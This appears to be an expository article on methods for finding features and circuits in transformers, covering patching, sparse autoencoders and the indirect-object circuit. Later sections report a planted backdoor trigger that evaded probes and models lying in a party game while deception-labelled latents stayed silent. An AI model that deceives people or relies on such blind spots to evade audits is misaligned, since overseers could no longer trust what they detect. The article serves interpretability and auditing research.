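# Hand-picked candidates and systematic scans in the search for features and circuits in neural networks

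## Features, circuits and the two ways of looking for them

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of the computations inside neural networks and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. A neural network learns its algorithms from data, so its developers can read every number in it and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Research on a particular behaviour therefore tends to begin with a search for the internal parts that produce it. Researchers can test parts they already suspect, or score every part by one rule and follow up on those that score highest. How well either approach works depends on how the network stores and moves information, and on how much a test of a single part can establish.

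### How a transformer moves information

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The *residual stream* at a token position is the vector at that position as it changes from layer to layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool, describes it as the model's running state for that token. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

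Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then uses them to bring in a weighted mixture of information from their residual streams. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and has many neurons, each producing a single number from the current state. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, attention heads and MLP layers both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it.

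The addition matters a great deal for anyone searching the network. Since every layer only adds, the final state at a position is a sum:

final state = token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test bed, the sum includes the outputs of 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. The output of a head in layer 2 is still a term in the sum that a head in layer 9 takes as input, so the two heads are directly connected even though six layers lie between them.

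Researchers can therefore draw the computation as a graph. The *components* (heads, MLP layers or single neurons) are the nodes, and an *edge* runs from each component to every later one that can receive its output. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and edges that researchers propose as the part of the network that performs a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,000 edges. The graph gets larger if researchers divide the network more finely, for example by splitting each head into the part that determines where it attends and the part that determines what it copies, or by giving every token position its own node.

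### Features and sparse autoencoders

The architecture defines the boundaries between heads, but not where the model stores a given piece of information, which may be spread across many neurons. Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a direction in the network's activations (the vectors it computes as it runs) that represents a recognisable property of the input or output. For example, a feature might represent the presence of a curve in an image model, or the fact that the text is in French in a language model.

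Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a search over neurons is not enough to find individual features. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, and so represents them as directions that are only nearly at right angles to one another. Switching off a polysemantic neuron disturbs several features at once, which makes the result hard to interpret.

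A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

x ≈ r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

where the directions d stay fixed and the weights r change with the input. Training rewards a sum that comes close to x while leaving nearly all the weights at zero, so that only a few directions account for any one activation. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages on which its weight is highest.

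Labelling a latent does not show that the model uses it. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test of how well methods locate a variable that plays a causal role in a task. SAE latents did no better on it than the plain dimensions of the hidden vectors, and supervised methods did better than both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise describes SAEs as a dominant approach that supervised methods often outperform. This weakness matters less when researchers do not yet know what to look for, because a supervised method needs someone to name the property first, whereas an SAE produces a long list of candidates to examine without that step.

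### Patching, ablation and steering

Suppose GPT-2 small receives the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". A good continuation is "Mary". The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for the widely used software library TransformerLens, measures how strongly the model prefers "Mary" by the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For this prompt it is 3.34, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John".

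The *counterfactual prompt* changes one word so that Mary gives the bag and the answer should be "John". The same logit difference falls by 6.54 to −3.20. Some components between the changed word and the output must carry the information that accounts for this drop.

*Activation patching* tests them one at a time. The researcher runs the original prompt and saves the output of every head. Then comes a run on the counterfactual prompt, in which the researcher overwrites the output of a single head, say head 9 in layer 9, with its saved value and lets the rest of the computation continue. Everything after that head receives one altered input. The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

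recovery = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual)

If the patched run gave a logit difference of −1.90 (a made-up figure, for illustration), the difference would have risen by 1.30, and recovery would be 1.30 / 6.54, or about 0.20. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that this one head restored the original answer. A single prompt is weak evidence. Across the eight prompts in the demo, the logit difference ranged from 1.72 to 5.77, with an average of 3.55, and the demo uses the average when it patches all 144 heads in turn.

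The logit difference suits this job because anything that raises both names equally cancels out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it partly because it also detects components that work against the right answer. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch that simply damages the model will also lower the wrong answer's logit, so the difference rises because of the damage. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

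*Ablation* replaces a component's contribution with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another prompt. Zeroing is the crudest choice. An activation from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" carries information about the landmark, the language of the sentence and the kind of statement it makes, and zeroing removes all of it. Replacing it with the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and leaves the rest alone. Patching and ablation therefore overlap, and in practice the experiments differ in the direction of the swap.

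Copying original activations into the counterfactual run, as in the example above, tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the answers can differ. If component C works only when A and B both supply the right input, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone ruins the output. If C works when either A or B is right, restoring A is enough, and breaking A has no effect because B still supplies the right input. Language models contain cases close to this second arrangement. When researchers ablate certain heads, backup heads compensate, in one study for about 70% of the loss, so a search that only ablates would underrate the original heads.

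*Steering* intervenes on a direction rather than on a component, as patching does. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, and looks for a change in behaviour. Steering experiments need a comparison with random vectors of the same size, because adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model. Successful steering shows that the direction can change the output, but not whether the model normally relies on it.

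### Correlation, cause and explanation

Parts that correlate with a behaviour are much easier to find than parts that cause it. A common observational tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from the activations. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, used a probe and patching on number sequences where the steps between numbers begin to repeat but the numbers themselves do not. To continue such a sequence, the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number. A linear probe could read that step from the state at one token, starting at about the eighth layer.

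The probe showed that the step was present. To test whether the model used it, Chowdhury and colleagues ran a second sequence containing only the number 100 and patched in states from the first. The probability of the answer "100 plus the step" rose when the patch covered the same token, but only for patches from layer 14 onward. They attributed the failure of earlier patches to a mixing of the two runs, so the layers in between remain ambiguous, a problem the probe alone would not have revealed.

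Attention patterns can mislead in the same way. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, reports two first-layer heads whose attention was about equally concentrated on a few places, but ablation had a large effect for only one of them. Steering can fail in the same way. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a direction in a Qwen model that clearly separated addition from subtraction inside longer sums, but adding it to the activations did not switch the model's answers from one operation to the other.

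Showing that a component has a causal effect does not establish what it does, which takes a separate experiment. Quirke's best example concerns prompts about adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating five selected heads badly damaged the model's answers on these prompts and did much less harm to other tasks. For the leading head, restoring its normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head passes the operation to later layers, Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying something broader about the prompt than the operation. Quirke ran the full version of this test in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so the result does not rule out heads that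 pass on the operation elsewhere.

### Candidate selection, systematic scans and staged screens

*Candidate selection* means choosing which parts to test from prior knowledge, such as a theory of the task, a label on a latent or an earlier study. It requires fewer tests because most of the network is left out. It also makes results easier to interpret, because the researcher starts with a prediction that the test can contradict, such as that a particular head detects repeated names. The drawback is that researchers must know in advance what to look for. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection against hypothesis-driven methods in general.

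A *systematic scan* scores every part of a chosen kind by one rule. It can find parts nobody suspected. When the TransformerLens demo broke the logit difference down over all 144 heads, a few heads pushed strongly towards the wrong name, one of them enough to make it seven times as likely. Nobody choosing candidates from a sensible theory of the task would have listed those heads. Conmy and colleagues similarly report that an automated search found unexpected token positions that helped GPT-2 small choose the correct pronoun.

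*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, makes a related distinction between identifying the roles of components and identifying components for given roles. This corresponds only loosely to the distinction between scans and hand-picked candidates, because a researcher with a definite role in mind can still scan every attention head for it.

The compute needed for a scan grows quickly. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, takes 120,000 runs of the model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposes estimating all of these effects at once from gradients, with two forward passes and one backward pass, which he reckons takes about 30,000 times less compute. The estimates are rough, so he suggests patching the highest-ranked parts properly. This is a *staged screen*, in which a quick scan of everything selects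 the parts for a slower causal test. The second stage catches unimportant parts that scored high, so the errors to worry about are what Nanda calls false negatives, important parts that scored low and were never tested.

The choice between these searches matters especially for safety work, because an auditor may not know what form a harmful mechanism takes. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless stand-in for such a mechanism in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. During training, the developers of Gaperon-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had planted a trigger of three Latin words that makes it switch from English to French. Probes that recognised ordinary French text at every layer classified the triggered state as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though corrupting the last token position at any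 of those layers abolished the switch. An auditor who tested only the obvious candidates, French-looking features in those layers, would therefore have missed the trigger.

A scan of single heads would not have worked very well either. No head in the early layers accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. The signal stood out when Kulumba and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at one position, and again at the last MLP layer, which accounted for about 63%. So a scan also depends on choosing in advance which units to score, and on having the right prompts. Kulumba and colleagues already knew the trigger and could measure French against English directly, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have to find an input that sets it off before patching could show any effect.

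## Defining the behaviour, the comparison and the units before searching

Both kinds of search begin with the same decisions, which Conmy and colleagues described in 2023 as part of a three-step workflow that several earlier circuit studies had followed. Researchers first choose a behaviour, write a dataset of prompts that elicit it and choose a metric for how strongly the model shows it. Next they decide how finely to divide the network into a graph of components and edges. Then they run patching experiments to remove every component and edge that the behaviour does not need. They repeat the steps with a slightly different dataset or division until they are satisfied with the explanation.

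Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". A sensible ending is any two-digit number above 17, so they measured the probability of those endings minus the probability of the others. Their counterfactual prompts had start years ending in 01, which made almost every ending sensible.

ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, automates only the third step. A scan of all 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small doesn't require assumptions about which edges matter, but it still depends on what researchers chose to measure, compare and count as an edge. Those choices changed the results. On two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from other prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros, although zeroing is usually the cruder method.

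### What to measure

A narrow behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret, because a vaguely defined behaviour may draw on several mechanisms at once. The metric narrows the question further. For example, the logit difference between two names cannot be used to find the components that make the model expect a name at all.

Other metrics can distort the ranking of components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The log-probability barely changes once the model already ranks the right answer first. Accuracy misses any contribution too small to change the top answer, and gives all the credit to whichever component finally changes it. Running the model takes most of the compute in an experiment, so they suggest calculating several metrics each time and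 investigating any disagreement. A metric can also be based on activity inside the model. For instance, measuring how strongly one known head attends to the right name directs the search towards the parts that control that head.

### Two counterfactuals for one sentence

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. If a researcher swaps "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment can find components that track which leader the prompt names. It will miss those that establish that the answer should be a country, because they are equally necessary for both prompts.

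*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. It studies indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names to complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 steer later heads away from the repeated name, John. They might pass on the name itself ("avoid John") or the place where it first appeared ("avoid the second name"). To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues built different counterfactuals for the same sentences.

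One counterfactual puts new names in the same places: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". Patching the four heads from this sentence into the original run removes information about John's name but leaves the position correct. A second counterfactual swaps the first two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, but it now comes first, so the patch keeps the name correct and makes the position wrong.

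| Source of the four heads' outputs | Name signal | Position signal | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | correct | correct | 3.55 |
| New names, same places | unrelated | correct | 2.45 |
| Same names, first two swapped | correct | wrong | −0.99 |

The swapped sentence has the same right answer as the original, "Mary", and yet patching from it made the model prefer "John". Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fitted all six combinations of signals they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

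logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and an unrelated name counts as 0. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

The choice of counterfactual also determines which other heads a search finds. Wang and colleagues patched a group of earlier heads that detect the repetition. When the counterfactual changed the names' positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it had when they patched the four later heads. When it put new names in the same positions, the logit difference fell by less than 8% as much. A researcher who scanned every head using only the new-names counterfactual would have had little reason to follow up the earlier group.

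The same problem affects searches for safety-relevant behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a search for SAE latents that are more active on target prompts than on contrasting ones. One test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, varied only the contrasting prompts. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the targets were multiple-choice questions. The search failed completely when the contrast was Wikipedia or general web text, because a latent that responds to the multiple-choice format then stands out as much as one that responds to sycophancy. The choice of contrast mattered less for toxic text. Using web text changed nearly all the edges, but the steering vectors stayed fairly similar and still worked.

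Sometimes the choice of counterfactual matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of repeated segments in protein language models, reports that changing the counterfactual affected the size of the circuit more than it affected the underlying mechanism. Researchers can't tell in advance which case applies, so a search is worth running with more than one counterfactual. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes while exploring, to help narrow down what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes when confirming a finished circuit.

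### Whether one task means one mechanism

Most methods average each edge's score over all the prompts in the dataset, which makes sense only if the model handles them all the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) calls this workflow hypothesis-driven for that reason, even when an algorithm scores every edge. The paper tests the assumption on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks are IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box.

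They began by deliberately mixing two tasks, searching for one circuit in Llama on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding, and keeping the top 5% of edges. They scored it by *faithfulness*, which is 1 when the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 when it does no better than the model with the whole circuit ablated. The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits they found for each task separately. Those separate circuits failed on each other's task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 55% were shared only with the entity-binding circuit, 15% only with the addition circuit and 28% with both. A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

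Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants that kept the task but changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter, each with 600 prompts for the search and 200 for testing. For 136 pairs of variants across the three models, they checked whether the circuit from one variant stayed faithful on the other, allowing for sampling noise. Circuits stayed faithful in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen, a circuit from questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

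These totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways. The 86 one-way results are ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other. The 7 failures in both directions are therefore the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Testing transfer was the right choice, since differences in edges alone are weak evidence that mechanisms differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found circuits for a copying task that differed in structure but could largely stand in for one another.

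As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which groups the prompts before any averaging. Their implementation scores every edge separately for each prompt, then marks the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It compresses these marks into 20 numbers per prompt, clusters the prompts and runs an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

The clusters cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. They also mostly separated the variants in the 7 pairs that had failed to transfer. The cluster circuits clearly covered different variants in 4 of those pairs, while circuits from random groups of prompts did so in only 2. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Within tasks, Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters themselves, because the automatic criterion made too many. Clustering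 can therefore suggest where a task divides, but it still requires prior knowledge of the dataset.

### Heads, neurons, latents and edges

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to smaller ones. Edges, the connections between components, come last because patching them can distinguish mechanisms that patching whole components cannot. Suppose component A affects the output, and patching component B also changes it. Either A works through B, or A acts directly and B only amplifies the signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, but patching single connections gives different results.

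Smaller units take more computation to score, and their names can be misleading. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that by default defines an "MLP neuron" as one dimension of the vector that the layer exchanges with the residual stream. Most interpretability researchers use the term for a hidden unit inside the layer, and there are typically four times as many hidden units as dimensions in that vector. CircuitKIT can also score hidden units, so two studies of "neurons" may not have scored the same things.

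Using latents as units requires a trained SAE for every layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives this as the main reason for using SAEs on only one of its five models, since the other four would have needed 108 SAEs. It adds that one property may split across several latents, and that neuron circuits appear to be just as sparse as latent circuits. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) avoids choosing one size of unit by searching over layer blocks, heads and neurons in a single optimisation, though it can only return units of those kinds.

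Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the unit of explanation is a hypothesis. They say that researchers who get promising results from one kind of unit, such as single neurons, tend to assume that the behaviour is organised at that level. In the prefrontal cortex, task information can still be read from the population after researchers exclude the neurons that individually respond to it. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance. However, other studies have found single interpretable units that change a model's behaviour, so neurons are not always the wrong choice.

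Hu and colleagues recommend testing the neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population can do the same computation, and someone who finds a population-level pattern should check whether a few neurons are enough. They also advise reconsidering the unit at the end of a study. For example, separately trained SAEs can learn different individual latents that span much the same space. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B supports their advice, because it stood out in the whole residual stream but not in any single early head. Their argument lacks a rule for how many levels to test, and each extra level requires another search.

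### What merging token positions loses

Many automatic methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt by adding its scores at every token position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identified two errors that this causes. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Adding also favours edges with small effects at many positions over an edge with a large effect at one.

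They measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% from using a different sample of prompts. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their method scores each edge separately at every position and adds edges that run between positions through the attention heads. On the task about the length of wars, it found circuits about as faithful as those that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position. The method also has to search a much larger graph, with about 590,000 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and more than 25 million in Llama-3-8B.

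Positions are easy to compare when all the prompts have the same length. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt lines up with "Black Plague" in another. The set of labels, or schema, must also be chosen before the search. When a language model wrote the schema from the text alone, it put all four digits of the start year into one span, and small circuits became less faithful. When it was also told which tokens influenced the answer, it separated the last two digits, as the human schema did, and the results were about as good. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so IOI sentences that name Mary first need a separate dataset from those that name John first. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a simpler method, counting positions from the end, which guarantees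 only that the final tokens line up.

### Checks before spending compute

The model has to show the behaviour being studied. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave a valid answer to every prompt about the length of a war, while Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, scored 0%. Llama splits a four-digit year into three digits and one, so its training presumably included almost no years split after two digits. When the behaviour is a fault, the prompts to keep are those the model gets wrong. To study gender bias, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama gave the stereotyped answer, about 65% of the set.

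The counterfactual must also change the metric by a clear margin, because recovery and faithfulness scores divide by that change. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice test where the metric was −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the counterfactual. A circuit that produced 0.10 scored 2.15, where a perfect match scores 1, even though 0.10 is further from −0.04 than −0.16 is. The paper's alternative measure penalises deviations in either direction and gives this circuit 0.

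If a method subtracts one prompt's activations from another's at each position, the two prompts need to align token by token. If one name takes two tokens and its replacement takes one, every later token shifts by one position, and the search scores differences unrelated to the behaviour. CircuitKIT drops such pairs by default, which is safer than padding or cutting them, but researchers should check that the remaining prompts still cover the cases they care about.

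CircuitKIT runs these checks before a search and grades the dataset green, yellow or red. It also looks for duplicate pairs, unbalanced classes and answers longer than one token. A separate check catches pairs in which the supposed counterfactual is only a paraphrase, because both prompts then have the same answer and the pair gives the search no useful signal.

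## Choosing candidates from prior knowledge

Candidates come from several kinds of prior knowledge. A theory of how the model might solve a task suggests what sort of component to look for, and a study of a related task may already have identified some. Researchers who work with SAE latents can search a database for labels that match the behaviour, or run a few prompts on the topic and note which latents are active. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the latter method, followed by a test that clamps one of these latents (holds its activation at a chosen value) to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A candidate is only a guess until it is tested, and some of these sources produce much better guesses than others.

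### The indirect-object circuit

Later work often returns to the IOI study by Wang and colleagues, which in 2022 was, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. They began with a simple theory of how GPT-2 small could complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model could list the names, drop any that appear twice and output the one that remains. They could not tell from the theory which of the model's 144 heads carried out these steps, so they worked back from the output. They scanned for heads that directly affected the output, guessed what those with the largest effects did and tested the guess. Then they scanned for heads that directly affected those heads.

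Patching whole heads can't separate direct effects from indirect ones, so Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, which isolates the direct connection from a sender head to a receiver. The receiver is either the output or an input of another head. The method takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same for a counterfactual prompt with three unrelated names.
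3. Run the original again, giving the sender its counterfactual output and holding every other head at its original output. Record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the original once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.

The MLP layers recompute in the third run, so a "direct" path can pass through them but not through another head. The average fall in the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts measures how much the connection matters.

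The first scan used the output at the last token as the receiver. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the logit difference, and two in layers 10 and 11 lowered it. The three that raised it put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed the model's state at a name through each head's copying weights and checked whether the name was among the top five output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for these three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads *name movers*.

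An attention head compares a query vector from its own position with a key vector from each earlier position to set its attention weights, then copies value vectors from the positions with high weights. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the name movers' values only carry the name, and that the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to hold much about the task, so they limited the next scan to heads that affect the name movers' queries. The scan found the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They called these *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject).

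These four heads attend mostly to the second "John", yet they pass on the position of the first, so earlier heads must have brought that information forward. A scan of effects on the four heads' values found four earlier heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to the token just after the first "John", a pattern researchers already knew from *induction heads*, which continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of B after A B … A. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which record at each position what came just before it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for previous-token heads and found two, in layers 2 and 4. On random sequences, these two attended to the previous token more than any other head in the model.

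| Group | Heads | Role in the task | How the study found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output | scan of direct effects on the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to | same scan |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers away from the repeated name | scan of effects on the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | signal the position of the earlier occurrence | scans of effects on the S-inhibition heads |
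| Induction heads | 4 | signal the same position by another route | same scans |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | supply the induction heads | expected from the known mechanism, then located by a scan |
| Backup name movers | 8 | take over if the name movers fail | first scan repeated after ablating the name movers |

The 26 heads therefore came from a series of small scans, each guided by a hypothesis about where to look. Even the previous-token heads, the clearest case of prior knowledge suggesting a candidate, had to be located with a scan. The theory did not predict the negative name movers. The backup heads were found during a check for missed copies, when ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

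Some of the hypotheses that narrowed the search were weaker than others. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their search because ablating any one of them, apart from the first, did little harm. But when they ablated all the later ones together, the model could no longer do the task. Earlier knowledge of induction heads led to the correct heads, but in this task their output marks a position instead of predicting the next token, and the study did not explain how that works.

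### Components known from other tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used the IOI heads as candidates for a second task, Colored Objects, where the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They ran path patching on both tasks in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 appeared in both. Four appeared only in the IOI circuit (three inhibition heads and a negative name mover) and three only in the Colored Objects circuit.

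Merullo and colleagues scanned both tasks in full, so their counts can be used to check how well a shortlist would have worked. Testing only the 29 IOI heads on Colored Objects would have found 25 of that task's 28 heads, with less than a tenth of the tests needed to scan every head individually. The three missed heads matter because they carry information about which object the question asks about. Blocking such heads' attention to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Blocking it in three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

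The earlier circuit also helped explain why GPT-2 medium was bad at Colored Objects. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit work as it does in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. A scan of Colored Objects alone would have given little reason to try this, since those heads contributed nothing useful to the model's answers.

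Reuse on this scale depends on the two tasks needing similar steps. Merullo and colleagues note that the GPT-2 small circuit for completing the end year of a war shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit. A head's published role can also be unreliable within the same model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head that an earlier IOI study had called a previous-token head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. On 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

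### Picking latents by their labels

An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually labels them. Searching the labels for a word such as "deception" takes seconds. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this kind of search works for lying. They gave models the transcript of a party game in which the model is secretly the leader of one team and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Lying is the easiest way to win, and all 38 models lied at least once.

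In a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Of the expected latents, only the one labeled "secrecy in interactions" responded reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues then steered more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, and none of them stopped the model from lying when turned all the way down. A latent for bananas did control whether the model mentioned bananas, so the steering tool was working.

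The labels may be wrong. The latents may also track text about deception rather than the act of deceiving, or the lies may depend on many latents together. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. Still, an auditor who concluded that a model was being honest because its deception latents were inactive would have been wrong in most of these games.

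A latent can also match its label and still have an unexpected effect when steered. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose top passages supported the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the latent at the strongest setting reduced this rate to zero, although the label implies an increase. At half that strength, the model dropped the disclaimer and answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of those answers were fully coherent, so damage to the model explains part of the result. The switch was much cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where suppressing a similar latent replaced the disclaimer with fluent answers that used "we".

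This kind of switch may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no other coherent example in a preregistered screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents. They attribute this to the model, whose text was already breaking down at the steering strengths that changed its style. A steering run at one strength is therefore a poor check on a label.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain many of these failures by separating what activates a latent from what the latent does to the output. Both of their measures start from the 20 tokens that get the highest logits when they pass the latent's direction through the model's unembedding step, as if it were a final state.

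The *input score* compares this list with the text that activates the latent. In each of up to 100 passages where the latent is strongly active, they pick out the token that activates it most:

input score = share of the top activating tokens that are on the latent's list

The *output score* measures an intervention. Arad and colleagues strongly amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked token from the list and combine its rank r with its probability p, where V is the size of the vocabulary:

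P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

A latent scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next. In practice, that probability is close to zero without steering, so one run of the model per latent is enough.

The two scores can differ widely. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect until the model broke down and repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Someone choosing latents by the passages that activate them would have had little reason to pick this one.

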